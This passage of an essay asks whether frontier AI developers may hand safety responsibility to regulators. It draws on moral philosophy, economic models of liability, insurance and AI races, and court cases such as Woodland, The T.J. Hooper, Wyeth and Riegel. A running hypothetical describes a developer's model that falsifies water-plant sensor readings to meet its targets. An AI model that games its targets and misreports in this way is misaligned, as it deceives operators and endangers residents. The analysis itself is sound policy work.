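Robert Goodin, whose work informs the earlier example of the ship's captain, argued in "Apportioning Responsibilities" (1987) that someone who delegates a task remains responsible for supervising it, as a builder does after hiring an electrician. His argument could extend to firms that delegate safety to regulators.

The same could hold when public officials do the work. A developer could rely on a competent inspectorate to test whether its model helps people make chemical weapons, as the captain relies on the first officer to steer. But the developer would have to check that the inspectorate runs those tests and keeps running them.

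A developer only has to supervise the outcome of regulation, which does not require authority over the regulator. It has no such authority and should not have any, since a firm that supervised its own inspectors would destroy their independence. Although it cannot order an inspection, it can find out whether one took place, report what the inspectors missed, and change or withhold its own model.

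A defender of full delegation might also say that the public's safety was always the state's responsibility, so the developer had nothing to delegate. Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) suggests a reply. It traces special responsibilities to the fact that some people are particularly vulnerable to what others do. People who might die because of a model are vulnerable to the developer, which made it and can withhold it. They are also vulnerable to the regulator's mistakes, but that does not make them less vulnerable to the developer.

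If the regulator fails to do its part, it may seem unfair to expect the developer to do more. Suppose three strong swimmers see three children drowning, and one swimmer walks away. In "Taking Up the Slack?" (2011), David Miller argued that justice requires people in such situations to do only their fair share, so the two remaining swimmers must save one child each. In his view, the swimmer who left is still responsible for the third child, and the others do more than justice demands if they save that child too. Critics include Anja Karnein, who argued in "Putting Fairness in Its Place" (2014) that there is a duty to take up the slack. Any fair complaint the swimmers may have is against the one who left, not the child, who needs help as much as before.

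AI developers differ from these swimmers because they helped to create the danger. Even on Miller's view, a developer's fair share includes making its own model safe. A developer would be taking up slack if it repaired a rival's model or paid for a public laboratory that the government should have funded. Miller's argument is a reasonable defence for a developer that refuses to do such things year after year.

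A less clear case is one in which a regulator promises to design a test that requires secret knowledge of weapons, then fails to do so. If the developer has to design the test instead, it could fairly ask the state to pay for the extra work. But the unfairness would not entitle the developer to release the model untested, because it could keep strangers safe simply by waiting.

### When a rival will release the model anyway

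The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people could have good reason to refuse harmful work even if someone else would do it, because they have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. In 1973 he imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but could get a job researching them. If George refuses, another chemist will take the job and do the research with more zeal. A company faces a similar problem when delaying a dangerous model may seem pointless because another company will release an equally dangerous one next month.

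Heath thinks that competitive pressure can excuse a company's misconduct but never justify it. An excused act is still wrong, but whoever commits it deserves less blame. A company that refuses to cut corners when its rivals do may go out of business, whereas surgeons are under no pressure to copy a colleague who performs unnecessary operations. Blunden reports that Heath later limited the excuse to firms that are trying to bring other firms into line, for instance by supporting regulation. A developer could not use this excuse while lobbying against a rule that would also bind its rivals.

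Others are more lenient. Green (1991), in *When is "Everyone's Doing It" A Moral Justification?*, proposes five conditions under which a widespread but undesirable practice can justify joining in, rather than merely excuse it. *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* says that the burden of obeying the law is arguably unfair when compliance is expensive, competition is tight, and rivals break the law with impunity or treat light penalties as a business cost. Such unfairness gives a firm a good case for better enforcement, but a much weaker case for endangering outsiders, who have not treated it unfairly.

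Whether restraint is useless depends partly on the size of the risk and how likely another company is to create it anyway. Suppose that releasing company A's model creates a 2% chance of a disaster that would kill 100,000 people, or 2,000 expected deaths. If A holds back, there is a 90% chance that company B will release an equally dangerous model instead. A's restraint still prevents 200 expected deaths. If B needs another six months to release its model, researchers also have that time to look for a fix.

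If developer B will release its model whatever developer A does, the good A does by holding back depends on how much the two models' risks overlap. If both models could leak the same recipe for a new poison, A's release may add almost no risk, because the recipe needs to leak only once. But if each model has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, A's release raises the chance of at least one disaster from 2% to 3.96%. In that case, A's restraint does nearly as much good as it would if B did not exist.

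The objection therefore defeats a duty only in narrow circumstances. The duty must exist solely to prevent the bad outcome, and the rival's release must be practically certain, come as soon as the firm's would, and do as much harm. The firm's restraint must also have no other useful effect, such as giving a regulator time to act or encouraging the rival to wait.

Some duties may not depend on the outcome. A hired killer is not excused because the client had someone else ready to do the job. People who think companies have a duty not to inflict wrongful harm themselves, as well as a duty to help reduce it, can argue that a developer is likewise not excused because another company would have caused the same harm.

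More often, a rival's presence changes what a duty requires. A developer that would achieve little by withholding its model may do more good by warning the rival, publishing the test that revealed the danger, or supporting a rule that binds them both. It may occasionally be right to release a model early so that customers do not choose a less safe one. But the developer would need good evidence that its model is safer and that customers would otherwise go to the rival. It should also be suspicious of its own judgement, because it stands to profit from the early release.

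Companies can also make a prediction come true by acting on it. If company A releases its model because it expects company B to release one, and B reasons the same way about A, both are right, although both might have waited if they had trusted each other. They cannot always agree to wait, because competition law widely prohibits firms from agreeing not to compete, as Heath points out. This gives a careful developer its own reason to want outside regulation.

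### One hazard under Friedman, Heath and Goodin

A hypothetical frontier developer, Larch, is two weeks from launching a new model. Its staff discover that when the model runs a water treatment plant for several weeks, it occasionally falsifies sensor readings to meet its targets. The country's AI law covers weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination, but not this kind of fault. The regulator doesn't know about it either, because it sees only the results of legally required tests, and the fault appears only in long simulations on Larch's own computers. With two weeks left, the regulator probably won't get the fault corrected in time.

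Several water companies plan to use the model. Larch estimates a 5% chance of a poisoning that would do £2 billion of harm to residents, an expected loss of £100 million. Residents would find it hard to prove what had happened, so Larch expects to pay only £10 million of that in compensation. It could prevent the harm by blocking the model from running water plants until engineers have fixed the fault. This would cost Larch £15 million in profit and its customers £5 million in savings.

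If Larch counts only its own money, it will not use the block, since £10 million is less than £15 million. Friedman's ban on deception would still forbid it to assure the water companies that the readings are reliable. A water company that learned of the fault might well cancel its order, in which case honesty would protect residents about as well as a duty of care. But the company might go ahead, because residents would bear most of the harm, not the company or Larch. Friedman would then probably let Larch sell the model, unless ethical custom forbade it. Staff who disagreed could resign or try to persuade legislators, but legislators are unlikely to pass a law within two weeks about a fault that is new to them.

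Heath would require the block because it costs £20 million in total and prevents £100 million of expected harm, £90 million of which Larch would otherwise impose on strangers. If the regulator later proposed a sensible rule about AI in water plants, he would also forbid Larch to oppose it.

But Heath's answer may depend on the figures. If the expected harm were only £15 million, the block would cost more than it saved, and a simple comparison of costs would favour release. Blunden reports that another critic, Moriarty, objects that Heath claims to use the Pareto standard but relies on comparing total gains and losses. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, so Larch would have to compensate the residents, and it could not compensate those who died. Endörfer and Larue's version would not need this calculation, because the harm is serious and foreseeable and the residents never agreed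 to it.

Goodin's account starts with the outcome, keeping the residents' water safe. Larch should tell the regulator what it has found and ask whether anybody can act before the launch. If the regulator has the powers and the time, Larch can leave some of the work to it. If the regulator replies that it has no authority over water plants, Larch knows nobody else is protecting the residents from this fault, and it must use the block. It must also check that the block works, since a water company might get access to the model through a reseller. It must keep checking after engineers fix the fault.

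Suppose that in two months a rival will offer the water companies a model with the same fault. Each plant uses only one model, so the rival's model would replace Larch's, and the block would protect residents for only two months. Larch should still use the block, but should also give the rival and the water companies the test that exposed the fault. The water companies could then refuse any model that fails, and Larch would have a good chance of winning their business if it fixed its own model first.

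## Economic models of rules, liability and competition

Larch had little financial reason to keep its model out of water plants, because it expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm. Economists have studied this problem for decades, usually by modeling firms that care only about money. Managers often care about other things too, but fully delegating safety to external regulation has to work even when they don't.

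### Lawsuits and safety rules

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with safety rules set in advance. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, presented a mathematical model that left out running costs. A firm spends *x* on care, and more care lowers *p*(*x*), the chance of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the firm minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a firm with assets *y*, whose victims sue with probability *q*, minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If the harm is £1 million, the firm has £400,000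 and victims sue half the time, the firm takes only as much care as it would if it were certain to be sued for a harm of £200,000.

The regulator in this model cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the best single standard makes each spend $86.12 on care. Liability alone does better than this standard if firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, but worse if they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

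Combining regulation and liability is often best. If firms have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the regulator can lower the spending it requires to $70, because the fear of being sued makes most firms spend more than that. If they have $60,000 in assets and face a 50% chance, liability adds nothing, and every firm spends exactly what the rule requires, even those for which the rule is too lax. The worst AI harms resemble the second case, since they could far exceed a developer's assets.

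Shavell's four factors do not all favour the same tool for frontier AI. A developer sees its model's behaviour before a regulator does, which favours liability, because the regulator may write rules against the wrong danger. But Shavell also considered cases in which each side knows something the other does not. A developer may know how well its model explains virology, while a government may know from secret intelligence that a terrorist group has a laboratory. A developer that underestimated such groups would take too little care even if it had to pay for all the harm.

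Developers' ability to pay is a reason to regulate against disasters, whose damages they may be unable to cover, but not against everyday harms, since a large developer can easily compensate a patient for a faulty medical summary. The chance of a lawsuit depends on whether victims can trace the harm, and someone who loses money to an AI-written scam may never find out which model wrote it.

Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, notes that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not harm occurs, while courts act only after harm. Inspecting every small company that builds a product on somebody else's model would be expensive, but inspecting the few companies that train frontier models would cost little compared with the damage a disaster could do.

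On balance, these factors support leaving many everyday harms to the courts and regulating catastrophic ones in advance. But regulators are likely to know least about new and extreme dangers, where courts are also least useful. In terms of the five conditions of delegation, liability can partly make up for poor information, but only when the firm can pay damages.

Developers might object to facing both rules and lawsuits. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that courts make mistakes, and that unpredictable lawsuits discourage innovation and other useful activity. They think a firm that meets safety standards should be free from liability altogether when its activity is worth more to society than to the firm and the standards rest on good information about how risky firms are. This is perhaps the closest that economic theory comes to full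 delegation. A well-studied medical tool might qualify, but a new frontier model probably would not, because removing liability would also remove a reason to look for dangers that the standards miss.

### Harms that no firm can pay for

A firm is *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Such a firm takes too little care and may also take up an activity it should have avoided. For example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

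In a hypothetical example, a precaution would cost an AI developer $20 billion and cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. This would reduce society's expected losses by $50 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the developer has only $500 billion in assets, which is the most it can lose. The precaution would reduce its expected liability by only 0.5% of $500 billion, or $2.5 billion, so the developer declines to take it.

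A regulator could fine the developer for leaving the precaution out. The developer is $17.5 billion better off without it, so the expected fine *qF* must exceed that, where *q* is the probability that the regulator detects the omission and *F* is the fine. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $175 billion, far more than any fine in today's AI laws. If the chance were below 3.5%, no fine would work, because it would have to exceed everything the developer owns. A regulator that was certain to detect the omission would need to threaten a fine of only a little more than $17.5 billion, or could refuse to let the developer release the model.

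The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell shows that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because a firm that takes proper care pays nothing. If courts treated the precaution as part of proper care, taking it would save the developer its whole expected liability of 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. That is twice the saving under strict liability but still only a quarter of the precaution's cost.

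This analysis assumes that the developer cares only about its expected profit, has no insurance, and agrees with everyone else about the probabilities. It also assumes that courts still work after the disaster, that victims always win, that the regulator knows the precaution exists, and that the developer pays the fine whether or not a disaster happens. Some of these assumptions make the developer look more careless than a real one, whose managers might fear prison or want to avoid killing people. Others make it look more careful. For example, if victims won only half their cases, the precaution would save the developer just $1.25 billion under strict liability.

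*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a much smaller harm of $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, while many start-ups plausibly could not. Trout also doubted that having too little money was the industry's main problem. He guessed that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but it is a reason not to treat larger penalties as a complete solution.

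### Effort that nobody measures

Rules can also change what a firm does with its existing safety budget. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. For example, a teacher may prepare pupils for a test and encourage them to think for themselves. If the school pays a large bonus for test scores, the teacher will spend more time on the test and less on everything else. A fixed salary can be better than any bonus when tasks compete for the same effort and the unmeasured one is important enough.

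A developer's safety staff might have 1,000 hours before a launch and plan to spend half on a legally required test for chemical weapons and half looking for faults that nobody has thought of. A new law then imposes a heavy fine for poor test results, so they spend 900 hours on the test. The developer's score improves, which satisfies the regulator, but the 400 hours taken from the open-ended search might have revealed a worse danger. Shavell's model excludes this outcome because it has only one kind of care, so a higher standard never reduces care.

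This problem depends on the two tasks competing for time. A developer could hire more people, and a tool built for the required test might also help with the wider search. A regulator could also vary its tests or keep some of them secret, so that the best way to pass is to make the model safer. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A developer could have one team for the required tests and another for the wider search, whose pay does not depend on any score.

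Customers create a similar imbalance. Trout argues that competition encourages developers to fix frequent faults, such as invented facts, because a company that solves them will win business. Preventing rare disasters brings no such reward. Coverage requires more than a rule for each known danger, because strong incentives to address those dangers can draw effort away from the search for unknown ones. Developers therefore also need staff who want to look for unknown dangers even when nobody outside the company will notice.

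### Races between developers

A race can make developers careless even if each would suffer fully from a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

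A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the benefit of reducing safety slightly to improve the chance of winning equals the added risk of winning with an unsafe AI. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1.5, each team chooses 0.75, so the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams, it rises to 70%.

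One might expect information to help, but it makes things worse. For two teams and *μ* = 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1) | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Information is harmful because teams can use it to work out when cutting corners would help them win. Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by 0.2 and that enmity is full. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.3, which would give it nearly a 30% chance of success instead of none. To discourage this, the leader cuts its own safety to 0.2. The rival could then win only by taking no precautions, which would be pointless because its AI would certainly cause a disaster. The leader wins, with an 80% chance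 of disaster. If the gap had been 1 or more, the leader could have been completely safe.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* later modified this result, since rivals may also discover that they are far apart and so compete less. In its model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes people better off.

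These models are a reason to design transparency rules carefully, because the information a regulator needs could make a close race more dangerous if rivals had it too. Developers could report their capabilities to the regulator in confidence. But the models only cover knowledge of how close rivals are to winning, so they give no reason to hide test results that reveal a dangerous fault. Publishing those results might help every developer fix the same fault.

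In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed how 338 participants behaved in a simple race played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

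The researchers had predicted that players facing a 90% maximum would choose unsafe development less often than those facing 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to choose it more, but this link was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

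The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions failed, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer may endanger strangers. Still, in both the experiment and the race models, a rival's actions can matter more than the size of the penalty. A rule that visibly restrains every developer might therefore achieve more than a larger fine that few expect to be enforced. The rule would have to cover the rivals that matter, including those in other countries.

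### Rules for developers and their business customers

Legislators must also decide whether to regulate frontier developers, the specialist companies that adapt their models for particular uses, or both. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak rule that applies only to specialists can make products less safe.

In a simple version of their model, each point of safety brings in £4 million of revenue, which the developer and the specialist share equally. Each company's safety work costs, in millions of pounds, the square of the number of points it adds, so one point costs £1 million and two cost £4 million. Without any rule, each company adds one point, so the product has two points of safety and each company makes a profit of £3 million.

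Now a law requires the specialist's product to have at least 1.8 points. The developer stops its own safety work, because the specialist must do whatever is needed to reach 1.8. The developer's profit rises to £3.6 million, while the specialist's falls to £360,000. The product is less safe than before, although both companies obey the law. The developer has in effect delegated its safety work to a customer who is worse placed to do all of it.

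A better rule would require the developer to supply 1.2 points and the finished product to have 2.4. Each company would add 1.2 points and make a profit of £3.36 million. The product would be safer, and both companies would earn more than without a rule. They might not manage this by themselves, because each would be tempted to do less once the other had promised to do more.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, did not find that weak rules backfire. The paper uses a different model, in which several specialists compete, each negotiates a fee with the developer, and safety training reduces accidents at a rate based on research into how AI models improve with more data. Minimum standards for the developer or the specialists increase spending on safety, though strict ones may slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy also found that the developer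 may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full benefit.

Backfiring is more common in one model than in the other, but both provide reasons not to regulate specialists alone. Their assumptions about companies' incentives are also fairly optimistic. Safer products earn companies more money in both models, and Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

### Making liability reach larger harms

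The simplest way to deal with firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause is to require them to hold a minimum amount of assets. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this can shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. A developer whose model had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm could hardly set aside that amount, even if the model were worth far more to society than the expected harm of $100 billion.

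Compulsory insurance requires less money up front. Suppose an insurer covered the full $10 trillion and could see whether the developer had taken the $20 billion precaution. It would charge $50 billion less if the developer had, so the developer would take the precaution. But Shavell showed in 1986 that compulsory insurance backfires if insurers cannot observe care, because the developer pays the same premium however careless it is and no longer has its own assets at stake. An insurer could probably check whether a developer had installed a security system, but not how seriously its staff took a strange test result.

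Commercial insurers also cannot cover such a large harm. Trout estimates that even the largest companies have no more than $20 billion of cover, and that American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in surplus funds. Adding $20 billion of cover to the developer's $500 billion in assets would raise its expected saving only from $2.5 billion to $2.6 billion. Existing policies almost certainly exclude some of the harms that matter most, such as failures of critical infrastructure.

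Trout nevertheless favours compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes. Besides inspecting developers, insurers can fund safety research and insist on minimum precautions, and they do not have to win the race for customers. He recommends a specialised insurer for a few large developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. He may benefit from the idea because he works for a company that insures AI risks, although the company did not fund his research. An insurer owned by developers might also be less independent and reluctant to impose expensive precautions on them.

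For harms beyond the commercial limit, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to risk. In the $10 trillion example, the developer can cover $500 billion and the government would insure the other $9.5 trillion. A fair premium would be $95 billion without the precaution and $47.5 billion with it. The precaution would therefore save the developer $47.5 billion in premiums and $2.5 billion on its own liability, for a total of $50 billion, the same amount society saves. The premium works like a tax on risk, so it can influence a developer even if the disaster would leave nobody to compensate.

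The premium is hard to set. If officials thought that the precaution cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, a tenth of the true figures, the premium would fall by only $4.75 billion and the developer would again decline. The state would need to know almost as much as a good regulator, and it might be tempted to give an important national company a discount. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach in American nuclear law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability for accidents at the most insurance that the industry could buy. The paper points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

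In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. If an AI system injured a few people in a way that could easily have killed millions, the developer would pay for the injuries and also for some of the risk of the larger disaster, before any such disaster happened.

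Suppose the fault behind the $10 trillion disaster also has a 20% chance of first causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage, and the precaution would halve that chance. Total damages of just over $175 billion for the accident would make the precaution worthwhile for the developer, since avoiding a 10% chance of paying them is worth $17.5 billion. The developer could pay that much, but not $10 trillion. However, the damages would be 175 times the actual harm, and American courts usually allow only a small multiple. The proposal also works only if a smaller accident comes first, victims can trace it to the developer, and a court recognises it as a warning. A developer facing such damages would have a strong reason to conceal near misses.

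### Private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed using competition to solve the information problem. Governments would set the results developers must achieve and license private regulators to make sure they do. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator. These regulators could pay enough to attract experts and would profit from finding better ways to test models, while the government would decide how much risk was acceptable.

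With licensed private regulators, both the state and developers would delegate part of their responsibility. This could improve information and speed up correction, but it puts the regulators' independence at risk because developers choose and pay them. A regulator with strict tests might lose customers to a more lenient one. The government would have to withdraw licences from regulators that were too lenient.

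*Both Eyes Open* (2023), by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, models a market in which private regulators oversee AI developers. In their model, developers and regulators gradually copy whatever has worked well for others. If the government pays regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch, the bounties stop once good regulators have made developers behave safely. Regulators then spend less on detection, and developers learn that they can take risks again.

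The researchers recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour that they should have detected. This rewards a regulator whose developers are safe, and gives it a reason to keep looking for unsafe behaviour. But the government must find out what the regulator missed, perhaps by repeating some of its tests. If a danger is rare and no existing test can detect it, the government might learn of the mistake only after a disaster.

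## What the law says about duties that cannot be handed over

Courts have been deciding since at least 1861 whether people who arrange dangerous work can pass responsibility for it to someone else. Most of these cases concern contractors, but some concern companies that obeyed their regulator but still hurt people.

### Hiring somebody else to do the work

If a shop hires an independent courier who carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the cyclist can normally sue only the courier, because the shop doesn't control how the courier drives. A *non-delegable duty* is an exception that makes whoever hired the contractor liable too.

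In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a ten-year-old girl had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson. A contractor had supplied the swimming teacher and the lifeguard. The UK Supreme Court held that the council responsible for the school would be liable if either had been negligent. Lord Sumption explained that a council can usually delegate the work, but "the duty itself remains the defendant's".

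A non-delegable duty is stricter than a duty to supervise. A builder who picks a good electrician and checks the wiring now and then has supervised properly, but under a non-delegable duty the builder would still be liable if the electrician made a careless mistake. Lord Sumption cited a 1930s case about a coal mine, in which Lord Macmillan wrote that an owner cannot escape liability "by merely proving that he has appointed a competent agent". The owner may make the contractor promise to cover the cost, but injured people can still claim from the owner.

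English courts impose duties that cannot be delegated where a vulnerable person is in the defendant's care, such as a pupil or hospital patient, and for some especially hazardous work. A frontier developer has no prior relationship with most of the people its model might harm, so those people would have to rely on the hazardous-work cases if they sued. Lord Sumption thought many of those cases rested on "arbitrary distinctions" between ordinary and extraordinary hazards and might need re-examining.

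American courts have developed the idea further. In 1988 thirteen-year-old Jerry Saiz died at a high school football game in New Mexico after touching a metal fence and a metal pipe on a light pole at the same time. About 25 years earlier, the contractor who installed the lights had left out a plastic part that the electrical code required. In *Saiz v. Belen Sch. Dist.*, Chief Justice Ransom (1992) held that the school district was directly responsible for the missing part, regardless of whether the contractor had an excuse or how carefully the district had tried to have the work done properly.

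Ransom limited this rule to *inherently dangerous* work, which is very likely to cause harm unless somebody takes reasonable precautions. American law is stricter about *abnormally dangerous* activities, such as blasting with explosives. Someone who hires a contractor for such an activity remains liable even if everybody took all reasonable precautions.

Frontier AI does not clearly belong to either category. A model that would almost certainly help fraudsters without safeguards might count as inherently dangerous, but one with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe might not, because Ransom required a strong probability of harm.

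To decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, courts often consult the Restatement, an influential summary of American law quoted in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*. The Restatement requires that the activity pose a highly significant risk that reasonable care does not remove, and that it be uncommon. Shavell (2024) considers this last requirement a serious mistake because it excludes every dangerous activity that many people carry out. A court could call AI common because many people use chatbots, or uncommon because few companies train frontier models.

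### Obeying the law and following custom

A developer chooses its contractors but not its regulator, so the contractor cases answer only part of the delegation question. For firms that rely on regulations, courts have a separate rule that compliance does not by itself disprove negligence. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be driving carelessly. Breaking a safety law, however, can be enough to prove negligence. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, expects that meeting AI standards would likewise be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but not automatic proof.

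Following industry custom is not a complete defence either. The best-known American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had helped persuade the masters of four other tows to take shelter. The two tugs missed the forecasts because their only receivers, which were the masters' own, did not work. Only one company in the trade supplied its tugs with receivers.

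Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. A reliable receiver was cheap, and in his view a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A federal statute on ships' radios did not help the owner, because it covered transmitters for calling for help rather than receivers for getting news. Although the barges were also in bad condition and their pumps had failed, the court held tug and barge jointly liable to the owners of the coal.

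Hand added that some precautions are so important that a firm has no excuse for omitting them, even if every other firm omits them too. He did not need to go that far, since some tugs had receivers and others did not. If one AI developer regularly runs a cheap test for a dangerous fault and its rivals don't, a court could similarly use that developer's practice as evidence that the others were careless. Negligence law can thus fill gaps in regulation, but only after somebody has suffered a loss.

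Kierans and colleagues argue that this already gives voluntary AI standards some legal force, since American courts consider whether conduct was reasonable, not merely whether it was usual. Choi is less optimistic because existing standards are often vague. For instance, the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, leaves many thresholds to human judgement.

Choi suggests that courts might instead treat AI developers like doctors, who generally meet their duty of care if they follow an established school of practice. This would give developers room to try different methods while the field is changing, but it would also let them set much of the standard by which courts judge them, which Hand wanted to prevent. In Choi's version, experts would have to explain the industry's practices in court, and firms would remain liable for obviously unacceptable ones.

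### When a regulator has approved the product

A firm has a better excuse if officials have examined its product and allowed it onto the market. The US Supreme Court considered this excuse in two cases about products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, and reached opposite results in 2008 and 2009.

The US Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Phenergan, a drug for nausea. In 2000 a physician assistant injected it into Diana Levine by a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. Giving the drug through a drip would have almost eliminated this danger. The label warned about injection into an artery but not specifically about IV push, and a jury awarded Levine $7.4 million. Wyeth, the manufacturer, argued that the FDA had approved the label.

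The court ruled for Levine by six votes to three. Justice Stevens wrote that an FDA rule let manufacturers strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, which Wyeth could have analysed. Stevens wrote that the manufacturer "bears responsibility for the content of its label at all times". Wyeth might have escaped liability with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, but it had none.

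Stevens also doubted that the FDA could do the manufacturers' job. It had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and manufacturers knew more about their own products, especially as new risks emerged after sale. Lawsuits helped to uncover those risks. The FDA therefore lacked information, one of the conditions of delegation, which the manufacturers could supply.

The US Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery during an operation in 1996. The label advised against using it in arteries like his, and the doctor had inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, a review of safety and effectiveness that averages 1,200 hours. The court barred Riegel's claims by eight votes to one.

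The two products differed as follows:

| | Phenergan | The catheter |
|---|---|---|
| Had Congress barred states from adding safety requirements? | No | Yes |
| Had the FDA studied the feature at issue? | It had paid little attention to IV push | It had reviewed the design, manufacture and label |
| Could the maker improve safety without prior approval? | Yes, by strengthening the warning | No, not by changing the design or label |
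| Could an injured patient sue under state law? | Yes | Only over a breach of federal rules |

The most important difference was a clause in a 1976 law on medical devices that stopped states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The court treated a jury's finding of negligence as such a requirement. Congress had never passed a similar clause for prescription drugs. Justice Scalia defended the result in *Riegel* by arguing that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped.

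The clause did not protect every device. The Supreme Court had already let patients sue over a device that the FDA had authorised as substantially equivalent to an older one, because the FDA had not formally reviewed its safety. Most new devices in the highest risk class avoid premarket approval this way. In 2005 the FDA authorised 3,148 devices as substantially equivalent and gave only 32 full premarket approval.

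Even Medtronic kept some responsibility for safety. Manufacturers of approved devices must tell the FDA about new studies, deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and the FDA can withdraw its approval. Congress protected manufacturers from most lawsuits but still required them to monitor what their devices do. In her dissent, Justice Ginsburg objected that patients would have no remedy if a device met the rules but proved unsafe.

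### Which case an AI licence would resemble

An AI licence would have much the same legal effect as Phenergan's approval unless legislators added a clause like the one for devices. Frontier developers often change their models and safeguards after release, and new uses reveal faults that no examiner foresaw. Stevens's argument about information is therefore at least as strong for AI as for drugs.

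Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer whose model falsifies sensor readings in water plants, already had a licence when it discovered the fault. Under rules like those for Phenergan, it could restrict the model at once and inform the regulator, so it could not blame the regulator for any delay. Under rules like those for the catheter, it might need permission to change the model. A court could reasonably excuse it for not making the change while it waited for permission, but the wait would not justify continuing to sell the model to water companies.

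The case for protecting developers from lawsuits would be strong only if officials reviewed models as thoroughly as they reviewed the catheter, and if new faults could be fixed quickly. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires officials to approve each frontier model in this way before release. If legislators gave developers protection like Medtronic's under either law, patients and strangers would lose the right to sue without gaining an equivalent review.

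### Nuclear operators

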